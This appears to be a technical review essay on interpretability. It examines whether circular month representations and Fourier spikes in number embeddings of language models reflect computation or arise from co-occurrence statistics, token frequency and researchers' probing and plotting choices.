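Eleven months ahead is one month back, so $C(d) = C(12-d)$. The sine terms for $d$ and $12-d$ therefore cancel, and the last sum is zero. This leaves the original cosine times a constant, the eigenvalue. Starting from a sine gives the same constant, so the two waves have equal variance and make a circle when plotted against each other.

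But symmetry alone doesn't guarantee a circle in calendar order. In a corpus of only quarterly accounts, where months three apart occur together most, the wave that repeats every three months would have the largest eigenvalue, and the plot would put January, April, July and October on the same spot. To get calendar order, the score must also fall with the distance between months in a way that gives the slowest wave the largest eigenvalue.

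In Wikipedia it does. Karkada and colleagues found that the scores for months follow an exponential decay, added up over repeated years because an April can occur near the previous January or the next one. (Only the score of a month with itself departs from the curve, which shifts all the eigenvalues equally and doesn't change their order.) They let the year run from −1 to 1 and write $\sigma$ for the distance over which the decay shrinks by a factor of $e$. The squared amplitude of the wave with $n$ cycles a year is then

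$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}.$$

Take $\sigma = 0.5$, which is three months. Neighboring months then score about 0.76, months a quarter of a year apart 0.43, and opposite months 0.28. Put back into the definition of $M^\star$, this means that January and February occur together 2.2 times as often as chance predicts, and January and July 1.3 times as often. The formula is for a very fine calendar, but the exact values for twelve points are close:

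| Waves per year | $a_n^2$, fine calendar | $a_n^2$, twelve months | Share of variance (sine and cosine together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 10% |

A plot of the first two components shows the slowest wave and leaves out the other 44% of the variance. The third component belongs to the wave with two cycles a year, so in three dimensions the ring rises and dips twice on its way around, like the edge of a Pringle. With these numbers, the height of the ripple is 58% of the circle's radius. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found this kind of wave when they replotted the months and weekdays of Mistral 7B in three dimensions. It wasn't visible in the flat plots that made these circles well known.

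### Years have ends

Historical years have the same kind of decay but no wraparound, and the corners of the matrix matter again. For $\sigma = 0.5$, the equations in Karkada and colleagues' paper give components that complete about 0.73, 1.11 and 1.62 waves between the first year and the last. Because no two components have the same frequency, the years form an open curve, and the higher components add ripples to it.

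Years fit less neatly than months. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss the events of those years that their similarity to other years no longer depends only on the time between them. In Gemma, which reads numbers digit by digit, 1735, 1835 and 1935 come out similar because they share digits, not because of their history. Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 small spreads recent years further apart than early ones. Distances along its curve matched the calendar well (a correlation of 0.99) once they replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. They tried that scale after the plain one had failed, which makes the high correlation a little less impressive, but a model trained on web text could plausibly represent recent years in finer detail.

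### How well the prediction holds

Karkada and colleagues counted words in 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and computed the vectors directly from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$. The months came out as predicted, and so did the 365 dates of the year when they treated each date as a single word. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative amplitudes, but usually not the absolute amplitudes, because of the negative eigenvalues.

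Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the month analysis on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, 17 million tokens. The average score for each interval between months accounted for 87% of the variation between month pairs, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. The months' positions in the first two circles matched the theory with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second, where evenly spaced months would give 30 and 60.

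The mathematics also extends to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords occur close together depends mostly on their musical relation and hardly at all on the key. Vectors computed from those counts reproduce the circle of fifths, the ring on which musicians arrange the keys, even though a table of counts cannot compose music.

The theorems concern word vectors, so the evidence from language models is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove that it applies to them. Gemma's month activations do have the predicted shape, and the most telling detail is that "May" is out of place in the ring. "May" is also a common verb, which gives it the wrong neighbors in text, and it is misplaced in the Wikipedia vectors too (so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components). In Gemma, when the prompt is just the name of the month, "May" stays out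 of place through all the layers. This error is expected if the ring comes from word statistics, but there is no obvious reason for it if the ring was built for calendar arithmetic. If the prompt makes clear that a month is meant, the distortion fades from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't explain.

### Deleting every month pair

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring comes from phrases such as "between March and April" or from lists of months. They erased the relations between months by setting each pair in the table to the co-occurrence expected by chance, so all 144 entries in the months' block became 0. Deleting sentences instead would also have changed how months relate to other words.

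According to the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce those zeros, and the ring would disappear. But with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order (again with May left out of the PCA). The inner products between the month vectors even came close to the original scores, although the computation had not used those scores.

The months' co-occurrences with other words still contained the information. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* occurs more often near *August* than near *December*. For example, suppose a table covers only the words *December*, *January*, *ski* and *snow*, and every entry is 1 except the December–January entry, which is 0. The best one-dimensional fit to this table gives December and January an inner product of 0.67, because both months have to lie close to *ski* and *snow*,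 and in one dimension they can't do that without lying close to each other. With twenty winter words instead of two, the inner product rises to 0.92.

The same thing happens when the time of year affects the use of many words. The leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of those words, but the edit changes only 144 entries, so it barely affects the leading eigenvectors.

Karkada and colleagues then shrank the vocabulary to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still leaving out co-occurrences between months, and recovered the calendar order. They did not recover it when they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words. The result with seasonal words is weaker than it looks, because they selected those words by checking how each one lined up with the months in calendar order. The test with 1,000 dimensions avoids this problem because it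 used the whole vocabulary.

Co-occurrence with seasonal topics such as ski resorts and hurricanes is enough to put the months in a ring. Removing all the passages that list or compare months therefore can't rule out word statistics as the cause, even if a model retrained without those passages still has the ring.

### A circle that comes and goes with the size of the network

Word vectors are the easiest case for the theory, because they are trained almost directly to reproduce co-occurrence. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied a network with a different objective, an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller layer. Each input listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The lists didn't record word order, so the network couldn't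 have learned even that February follows January.

The months formed a circle in the network's weights. They also formed one when Prieto and colleagues ran PCA directly on the word lists, without a network.

This arrangement helps because the network has too few dimensions to give every word its own direction. When related words point in similar directions, each helps the network reconstruct the others. "December" in a passage, for example, adds to the evidence for "Christmas". When all the months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel because their directions are spread around a circle.

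As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the middle layer, the circle disappeared and the months moved toward separate, perpendicular directions. The Roman numerals, which are less frequent, kept their ordered arrangement up to larger layer sizes. In a small artificial version with twelve features and cyclic correlations, the circle remained in up to five dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each had its own direction. Co-occurrence can therefore produce a circle, but whether it does depends on how much the network has to compress and how it is trained. For instance, weight decay favored arrangements that follow the correlations.

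Prieto and colleagues contrast this with modular addition. Their own version of the toy model, again with modulus 113, was given each pair of numbers only once, so no two numbers occurred together more often than any others. The model's circles therefore must come from the task, not from correlations. Accuracy was still 94% when they kept only the sine and cosine directions of the embedding, but fell to 3% when they removed just those directions.

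They suggest telling the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the shape matches how often the items occur together. If the items don't co-occur in a cyclic pattern, the circle needs another explanation, and computation is a good candidate. But the months do co-occur in a cyclic pattern, so the test gives the same result for them whether or not a language model also computes with the circle.

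### What a ring of months is worth as evidence

Word2vec embeddings place the months in a circle even though word2vec does no modular addition. The circle alone is therefore not evidence that any model trained on the same text does modular addition.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that some model does calendar arithmetic on a circle. Suppose also that a ring of months is certain to be there if it does, and that word statistics will produce one 95% of the time if it doesn't. Finding the ring should then raise the researcher's estimate from 20% to just under 21%. These figures are invented, but any figures consistent with the co-occurrence results will give a similarly small increase.

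Some evidence that looks stronger also doesn't show whether a model uses a concept. Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes on the Wikipedia vectors of half the years between 1900 and 2020, and the probes could estimate the other half. They prove that this should work when the coordinates are slow waves, because a few waves added together can approximate a straight line. A probe can therefore read a concept from a model that computes nothing with it. Modell and colleagues likewise found that distances along the loop of dates in an OpenAI embedding model match distances in the calendar, with a correlation of 0.97. This describes the loop well but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

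A single cause is enough to explain the ring, the ripples and the misplaced May in both word2vec and a language model. The language model's ring could still have a different origin, but then all three similarities would have to be coincidences.

A better reply is that a structure's origin doesn't determine how a model uses it later. The toy network had to build its circles from scratch, while a language model gets a ring of months almost automatically from its training text. Later layers could learn to rotate that ring, which might well be easier than learning another method. Karkada and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that these shapes matter because models exploit them. Modell and colleagues add that even the ripples could be useful, because a curve that bends through more dimensions lets the next layer read off more functions of the date with a linear map.

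I think the reply is correct, but it shows only that a model could use the circle. Llama-3.1-8B could use it too, but Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds month numbers in base 10 instead.

The theory also predicts positions only for the words themselves, and researchers draw the line through them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined the space between the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. They collected web excerpts ending in a weekday and subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days. The activations then fell into seven clusters, with little between them. When they moved an activation around the ring at an early layer, the model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. We would expect this if the model had inherited seven separate positions rather than a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues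 stress that the result doesn't make the ring meaningless. It also doesn't rule out the Clock algorithm, since the toy network was also trained only on whole numbers.

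## Can the frequency of number tokens alone produce Fourier spikes?

The ring of months depends on which words occur near one another, but Fourier spikes in number embeddings can come from how often each number appears in the training text alone. People write round numbers far more often than nearby numbers, and round numbers are evenly spaced.

In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) analyzed over 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words. The number 100 appears 14,819 times, compared with 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. One reason is that people round when they don't know or need the exact figure, so some of those 100s stand for 98 or 103. People also use round numbers as benchmarks ("nearly 100") and sell things in packs of ten.

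Small numbers are more common than large ones. After allowing for that, Woodin and colleagues estimate that being a multiple of 10 makes a number about twelve times as common, with a further boost for especially round numbers such as 200 and 500. Being a multiple of 5 made almost no difference by itself across the range they studied, which goes up to a million, but some smaller multiples of 5 do stand out. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which tested how well language models count, looked for numbers that occur at least twice as often as each of their four nearest neighbors in a billion words of web text. Twelve qualified: the multiples of 10 from 20 to 100, plus 45, 75 and 95.

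The pattern continues well beyond 100. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira used a search engine to count the web pages containing each integer up to 100,000. Their December 2004 paper, *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, reports regular peaks at numbers ending in 0.

### From round numbers to spikes

Suppose each number from 0 to 999 appears $a$ times in a corpus, except that multiples of 10 appear $b$ extra times. Treat the count as a one-dimensional embedding and take its Fourier transform. At frequency $k/10$, for $k$ = 1 to 9, the constant $a$ cancels out. The 100 multiples of 10 all fall at the same point of the wave, so their extra counts add up:

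$$F_{k/10} = \frac{100\,b}{\sqrt{1000}} = \sqrt{10}\,b, \qquad \text{power} = 10\,b^2.$$

The extra counts also cancel at all other frequencies above zero, so the spectrum has equal spikes at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2 (the values of $k$ from 6 to 9 are mirror images).

The spike at period 2 is as tall as the one at period 10, even though 12 and 13 have the same count. A number's count can be used to tell only whether its last digit is 0. Guessing the last digit from the count would be right for every multiple of 10 and for one in nine of the other numbers, which gives 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for blind guessing.

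If each multiple of 5 also appears $c$ extra times, the power at periods 5 and 5/2 rises to $10(b+2c)^2$ and the other spikes stay the same. With $c = b/2$, those two spikes become four times as tall as the rest. Writing habits alone can therefore make the heights in a spectrum vary a good deal. A single very common number, such as 1, adds equally to all frequencies and so doesn't create a spike.

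### How counts get into a model's vectors

Storing token frequencies helps a language model predict the next token, even though it is never given a table of counts. The model's last step multiplies a final vector by a matrix with one row per token, and the results determine each token's probability of coming next. When the context gives few clues, the best prediction is close to each token's overall frequency. The model can make that prediction easily if the rows contain a direction along which tokens are arranged by the logarithm of their frequency.

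Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found such a direction in every model family they examined (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia). The direction is absent before training, but in Pythia the mismatch between the frequencies it encodes and the real ones fell tenfold within a few hundred training steps. They fitted the direction to most of the vocabulary at once, so it may follow the counts of number tokens more or less closely than those of other tokens.

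The Fourier transform treats each direction separately, so if the vectors follow log frequency along one direction, any spike in the spectrum of the log frequencies will also appear in the vectors' spectrum. Being twelve times as common adds about 2.5 to a number's natural log frequency, so the calculation above applies with $b \approx 2.5$.

These are output vectors, while researchers usually take the spectrum of the input embeddings. Many smaller models use one table for both, which is called weight tying. GPT-2 does this, as do the models that Fu and colleagues trained. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate tables. After they aligned the vectors with a linear map, the shared table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate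 output table and 0.53 with the separate input table. Output errors dominate the early training of a shared table, so it ends up suited mainly to prediction. For GPT-2 small, *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that word frequency lies roughly along one direction of this table.

Weight tying can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have separate tables and their number embeddings have spikes too.

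### The same spikes with and without the last digit

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. Since the raw counts have the same spikes, they asked whether the vectors contain anything more than the counts do.

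To compare designs fairly, they trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The tokenizer gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token. The models included a transformer, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a memory), and Gated DeltaNet, a more recent recurrent design. They trained mod-T probes to predict a number's remainder on division by $T$ from its embedding, and tested them on held-out numbers.

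A probe that guesses will be right half the time for $T=2$ but only a tenth of the time for $T=10$. To put these on one scale, Fu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

as a percentage, with 0 for chance and 100 for perfect accuracy. The transformer scored $\kappa = 85$ for $T=10$, which means that the probe got the last digit right 87% of the time. Gated DeltaNet scored 78. The LSTM and the raw counts stayed at chance, although the LSTM had *more* power at period 10 and its harmonics than the transformer did.

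In the invented corpus above, the counts would score 11 because the multiples of 10 stand out. Real counts do worse because other numbers can have high counts too. In the British National Corpus, for example, 3 is more than six times as common as 100.

Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29. Its vectors contain some information about last digits, but much less than the transformer's.

A probe can score low even when the activations contain the information. The transformer scored only 64 for $T=5$, or 71% accuracy. But a number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5, so the mod-10 probe's answers would give the correct remainder at least 87% of the time. The mod-5 probe does worse because it must group numbers ending in 3 with numbers ending in 8, and a linear probe can't always do that when the two groups lie in different places.

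### Why a spike doesn't guarantee a working probe

Fu and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. Group the numbers into residue classes, so that for $T=10$ each class contains the numbers with the same last digit. Each class has an average vector. The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far these averages spread from one another, and the within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how far the numbers spread around their own class average. If $\Phi_T$ is the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics, then

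$$\Phi_T = N \times (\text{total between-class scatter}).$$

The invented corpus is an easy check. Its nine spikes have a total power of $90b^2$. One class average is $b$ higher than the other nine, so the variance of the class averages is $0.09b^2$, and multiplying by 1,000 also gives $90b^2$.

The theorem states that power at these frequencies is necessary for a linear mod-T probe to work, but not sufficient. If $\Phi_T = 0$, all the classes have the same average, and the probe has no difference in averages to use. (Strictly, this is true of logistic regression, the type of probe they trained, and not of every linear classifier. Suppose three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers all have the value 0. The averages are equal, but a cutoff at −0.5 still classifies five of the six correctly.)

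To show that power isn't sufficient, Fu and colleagues construct a one-dimensional embedding. Write each number as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is its remainder and $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$ below it, and let

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

With $T=10$, $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, the number 347 has $r=7$ and $m=34$, so its embedding is $5 \cdot 7 + 0.03 \cdot 34 = 36.02$. All the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and all those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can separate the last digits perfectly.

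Setting $B=31$ moves 347 to 1,089, 348 to 1,094 and 357 to 1,120. The ten last digits now repeat about a hundred times along the line. A linear probe for ten classes can cut a line into at most ten stretches, and each stretch contains every last digit about equally often, so the probe's accuracy falls to about 11%. But $\Phi_{10}$ doesn't change, because the $B$ term moves every class average by the same amount.

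This example is weaker than it looks because a spike has to stand out from the neighboring frequencies, and the $B$ term adds power to those too. The power at period 10 is about $(AT/B)^2$ times that of its neighbors. This ratio is 2.8 million when $B=0.03$ but only 2.6 when $B=31$. At $B=50$ the formula becomes $e(n)=5n$, a straight line with no peak.

In a different example, the Fourier peak is clear but a probe performs poorly. Even numbers have an average value of 0.1 and odd numbers an average of −0.1, with random noise of standard deviation 1 added to each. Over a thousand numbers, the pattern contributes a power of $(0.1 \times 1000)^2/1000 = 10$ at period 2, while other frequencies have a power of about 1. Yet the best cutoff separates even from odd numbers with only 54% accuracy. The Fourier transform pools the small difference over all thousand numbers, whereas a probe has to classify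 each number from its value alone.

### What goes wrong in the LSTM

With many dimensions, the direction of the scatter also matters. Suppose the class averages differ along only one direction, with a variance of 1. If numbers with the same last digit have a variance of 0.01 along that direction, the classes are easy to separate, but if the variance is 100, they overlap almost completely. When the vectors have one direction of each kind, moving the periodic signal from the low-variance direction to the high-variance one makes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance 10,000 times smaller. The Fourier spectrum stays the same because it adds up the power in all directions.

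The LSTM's vectors are like this. Their within-class variance is 8,569 times as large in the noisiest direction as in the quietest (this ratio is the condition number of $S_W$). Their highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance in any direction is about a hundredth of the transformer's.

Word frequency could easily cause this. If the LSTM's embeddings mostly follow the counts, the small regular bumps at round numbers lie along the same direction as the large difference between common numbers such as 7 and rare ones such as 997. Fu and colleagues report that the LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the counts, and they suggest the LSTM learned little else about numbers.

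Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four didn't help, but giving the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's lowered the condition number to 1,048 and raised the probe scores from chance to 85 for even versus odd and 39 for the last digit. The optimizer (the rule for updating the weights during training) also affected the scores. The transformer scored 85 with Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW, although the spectra were nearly identical.

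### Removing information from the training text

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer fixed and changed the training text. In one version, they replaced each number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies of numbers. This preserved those frequencies but removed any relation between a number and its surroundings. In another, they replaced the sequence of numbers in each text with a sequence from other texts, which preserved the natural order of numbers but removed their connection to the words.

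The remaining versions left the text unchanged and limited how much context the model could use. Some models received only short windows of text. For others, an attention mask split the text into segments, each with a capped count of number tokens, and blocked attention between segments.

| Training condition | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77 |
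| Windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47 |
| One number per segment | 45 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Number sequences swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled from overall frequencies | chance |

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly identical in all ten conditions. The last row is the most direct evidence that frequency alone can produce them, because frequency was all the transformer could learn about individual numbers from the resampled text.

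The other rows show which parts of the context helped the transformer learn about last digits. With windows of two tokens, its only context was the token just before each number, and it still did better than the model trained on swapped sequences. The surrounding words therefore carry a good deal of information about the last digit. Nearby numbers add more, since the score rises from 45 to 77 as a segment grows from one number to eight.

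None of this involves training the model to add. Ordinary co-occurrence is enough to make the last digit readable, as with the months and the seasonal words, but frequency alone is not enough.

### When the model does learn from sums

Fu and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on nothing but addition problems. The results depended on how the tokenizer split the numbers.

For sums of up to nine digits, each token held three digits, so the model had to add in blocks and carry. If one block is 700 + 450, the output token is 150 and a 1 carries to the next block. Each output token is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. Both optimizers led to sharp spikes and near-perfect probes for $T$ = 2, 5 and 10.

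In three-digit addition, with totals of at most 999, every number was a single token and no total wrapped around. The spectra varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. Only one of the two AdamW runs learned to add new pairs. Fu and colleagues also trained circular probes for the last digit, which reached 84% test accuracy on embeddings from a model trained on nine-digit addition and 11% on embeddings from one trained on three-digit addition.

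The two tasks differ in more than tokenization, so a further experiment compared two tokenizations on the same task, six-digit sums. A model with three-digit tokens developed both the spikes and the readable remainders, while one with a single token for most numbers developed neither.

The number base also mattered. When Fu and colleagues wrote six-digit sums in base 15, the remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15 became readable. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Their explanation is that 10 and 15, unlike 16, each split into two factors with no common divisor, so a model can handle the two remainders separately and combine them. For example, an odd digit that leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 5 must be 3.

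That may be part of the answer, but it doesn't explain everything. Whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether the two numbers are odd or even, in base 16 as in base 10, so the model could still have used this pattern. And 113, the modulus in Nanda and colleagues' toy model, is prime and doesn't split into smaller factors, yet that network learned clean circles.

### How far the criticism of earlier work goes

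Fu and colleagues write that several studies inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra, including Nanda and colleagues' paper on the toy model and Zhou and colleagues' paper on addition in GPT-2-XL. They call this inference unreliable. Fu, Zhou, Sharan and Jia worked on both the GPT-2-XL paper and the new one, so the criticism is partly of their own work.

They are right about the inference, but neither study relied on it alone. Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from their network and measured the effect on its performance, and Zhou and colleagues filtered Fourier components out of GPT-2-XL's layers and measured the loss of accuracy. Finding useless spikes in an LSTM doesn't weaken those results. The criticism applies much more strongly to studies that present a spectrum of number embeddings without an intervention.

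The embeddings in GPT-2-XL also contain much more than frequencies. Fu and colleagues' probes scored between 98 and 100 on them for $T$ = 2, 5 and 10. In the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the probes also scored 84 for $T=7$, which a habit of rounding to tens can't explain. Fu and colleagues then extended the probes to numbers of up to six digits, reading the remainder from the last token in a middle layer, and again found nearly perfect scores for 2, 5 and 10. The last token always contains the last digit, which is enough to determine those remainders, so these scores are less impressive. For the smaller models they tested this way, the score for $T=7$, which depends on all the digits, was at chance.

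Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it decodes. To look for a link to behavior, Fu and colleagues trained two of their transformers further on addition. The one first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on resampled numbers. Both had the spikes, so the spikes can't explain the advantage. Decodable last digits may not explain it either, because resampling also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, including which ones are large.

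In an earlier, cleaner version of this test, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on addition, and it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it pretrained number embeddings, froze them and trained the rest of the model from scratch, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. The embeddings clearly contained something that later layers could learn to use, but the experiment doesn't separate the periodic part of the embeddings from the rest.

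A more specific test is to change how closely the embeddings follow a periodic pattern. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes probes based on sine waves that decode numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of several models, but not from those of OLMo 2 32B. In models with the pattern, the embeddings of some numbers fit it poorly, which accounts for some of the models' arithmetic errors. Moving those embeddings closer to the pattern improved accuracy. This is evidence that the models' answers depend on the pattern, but it doesn't show how the models add.

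## Can the search procedure itself produce the circle?

A circular probe can map almost any seven vectors to a perfect ring of weekdays. Suppose a researcher trains an affine probe (a linear map plus a constant shift) on the average activation for each day. If the activations have enough dimensions, the probe maps these averages exactly onto seven evenly spaced points on a circle.

### Seven points fit any circle

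In a space with six or more dimensions, the six arrows from Monday's average to the other days' averages will almost always be independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The seven points are then said to be in general position. A linear map can send independent arrows anywhere, so some affine map puts all seven days exactly on their assigned points. Similarly, any triangle in a plane can be stretched and sheared into any other.

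The argument does not depend on the order of the days. Placing them around the circle alphabetically would produce an equally perfect ring. Twelve months need only eleven dimensions for a perfect fit, and a residual stream has thousands, so a circular probe's fit to its own training data is no evidence of a circle.

Engels and colleagues knew that their probe could overfit, so they first reduced the activations to five principal components. This helps less with weekdays than with months. The average activations for the seven weekdays vary in only six dimensions after we subtract their mean, and five components keep five of those six. If the averages were unrelated random vectors and the components captured only differences between days, the best fit would still explain an average of 5/6 (83%) of the target circle's variance. For months, the figure would be 5/11 (45%).

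They used the probe to choose a plane in which to change the model's activations, and didn't offer the fit as evidence. They also tried a plane they had found by clustering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many rarely active directions. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where they had obtained both planes, moving the day's position in either plane changed the model's answer. At layer 6, the clustered plane still worked, but the probe's plane had almost no effect. The probe had probably picked up details specific to layer 8.

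A better test of a probe is to fit it to six of the days and see where it places the seventh. If the days really lie on a circle, the seventh lands in its proper place. If the seven vectors are all equally far apart, they contain no information about order, and the standard least-squares probe places the seventh at the average of the six assigned points. That average is directly across the center from the correct point, at a sixth of the circle's radius. Testing on new prompts about the same seven days isn't enough, because the probe has already been fitted to each day's position.

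### Order found without labels

PCA receives no day labels, so calendar order is much stronger evidence in a PCA plot than in a fitted probe. If we count rotations and mirror images as the same, $n$ items can go around a ring in $(n-1)!/2$ different orders. Vectors with no relation to the calendar would therefore show the seven days in the right order one time in 360, and the twelve months one time in 19,958,400.

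Searching through many plots weakens the weekday result. Suppose a researcher plots four pairs of components in each of 32 layers, for a total of 128 plots. If the plots were independent, the chance that at least one would show the weekdays in order is 30%. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above the 1 in 360 chance for a single plot. For the months, the chance across 128 plots is only about 1 in 156,000. Leaving out a month that doesn't fit, as Karkada and colleagues did with "May", doesn't make chance a plausible explanation either. If a researcher could drop any one month, the chance of finding the other eleven in order in a single plot would be at most 1 in 151,200.

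Choices like these are common. Engels and colleagues plotted the components that showed each circle most clearly, usually the second and third. They also scored 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 on two measures of whether a feature is truly multidimensional. The months cluster ranked 28th when they multiplied the measures but 105th when they combined them by rank. The weekdays cluster ranked 9th and 8th, respectively.

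The order of the months is strong evidence that the vectors reflect the calendar. It rules out chance but not word co-occurrence, which produces the same order.

### The cost of trying 500 periods

A search for Fourier spikes has a similar problem, because noise always has a tallest peak. In white noise, where every value is independent of the others, the power at any one frequency exceeds $x$ times the average with probability $e^{-x}$. The largest of $m$ such powers has an expected value of

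$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m$$

times the average. A sequence of 1,000 numbers has about 500 separate frequencies, which gives a tallest peak of about 6.8 times the average. A researcher who names period 10 in advance needs a peak of only 3.0 times the average to keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, while one who reports the tallest of 500 peaks needs 9.2.

Summing power over all dimensions, as in the spectra of number embeddings, makes chance peaks much smaller. With 1,000 independent noisy dimensions, the tallest of 500 peaks is about 10% above the average. But a researcher who inspects each dimension separately and reports the clearest wave has searched 500,000 combinations of dimension and period, and the tallest peak among them is, on average, 13.7 times the mean.

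Removing a trend can also favor certain periods. If we subtract from each value in white noise the average of the eleven values centered on it, the result has about 50% more power than the original at periods of seven to eight values. The amount of data matters too. A steady wave stands out ten times as far above the noise over 1,000 numbers as over 100. Humphries, a neuroscientist, shows that innocuous-looking choices of this kind can make dimension reduction look like either merely a convenient way to summarize neural data or a view of how the brain actually computes.

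### Why shuffling is too easy a test

To estimate what chance would produce, researchers often shuffle the order of the tokens and repeat the analysis. Shuffling removes any periodicity, but it also removes smoothness, so any smooth data will score higher than shuffled data, even if they are not periodic.

Red noise shows how large the effect is. It is a sequence in which each value equals $\rho$ times the previous value plus fresh noise, so it is smooth but has no preferred period. Relative to the average over all frequencies, its expected power at frequency $\nu$ is

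$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{1 - 2\rho\cos(2\pi\nu) + \rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a peak at a period chosen in advance has to reach these heights to be significant at the 5% level:

| Period | Expected power of red noise | Threshold from red noise | Threshold from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 42 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 3.0 |

At period 100, red noise would pass the shuffling test about 81% of the time. At period 2, the test is too strict and would miss a peak with a power of 1, even though that peak would be 19 times as high as the surrounding spectrum.

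A useful null model for a spike keeps the smoothness and removes the periodicity. Climate scientists needed such a model because temperature records are smooth, and PCA of time-shifted copies of a smooth record gives waves. They use Monte Carlo singular spectrum analysis, which Allen and Robertson applied to data with many variables in 1996. The researcher fits red noise to the record, generates many artificial records from it, and checks whether the real record has more variance along a given wave than nearly all the artificial ones. Because PCA picks directions that suit the real record, the researcher makes the comparison fair by running PCA again on each artificial record or taking the directions from the noise model.

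The same method would work for number embeddings. The researcher would have to estimate the noise from frequencies away from the suspected spike, because including the spike would raise the threshold used to test it.

### Rotations in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued over null models for circular patterns for more than a decade. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in a monkey's motor cortex rotates while the animal reaches for a target. They treated the firing rates of all the recorded neurons as a single moving point, reduced it to six principal components $X$, and used a method called jPCA to fit the equation

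$$\dot X = MX, \qquad M^\top = -M,$$

where $\dot X$ is the velocity of the point. A matrix with this symmetry makes the velocity perpendicular to the position, so the point circles the origin. jPCA can therefore fit a rotation to any data, and the evidence has to come from how well the equation predicts the recorded changes. The activity rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach. Churchland and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which each state of the population drives the next.

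*Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation* (Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues, 2019) reanalyzed the data from 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. The neurons reached their peak activity one after another, in roughly the same order each time. Such a sequence is enough to produce a rotation, because the responses are roughly shifted copies of one bump. When Lebedev and colleagues divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups and plotted the three averages against one another, they got loops without using jPCA. The loops remained when they shuffled the kinds of reach separately for each neuron. They could also fit Lissajous curves to the recordings by linear regression, which is the same problem the circular probe has.

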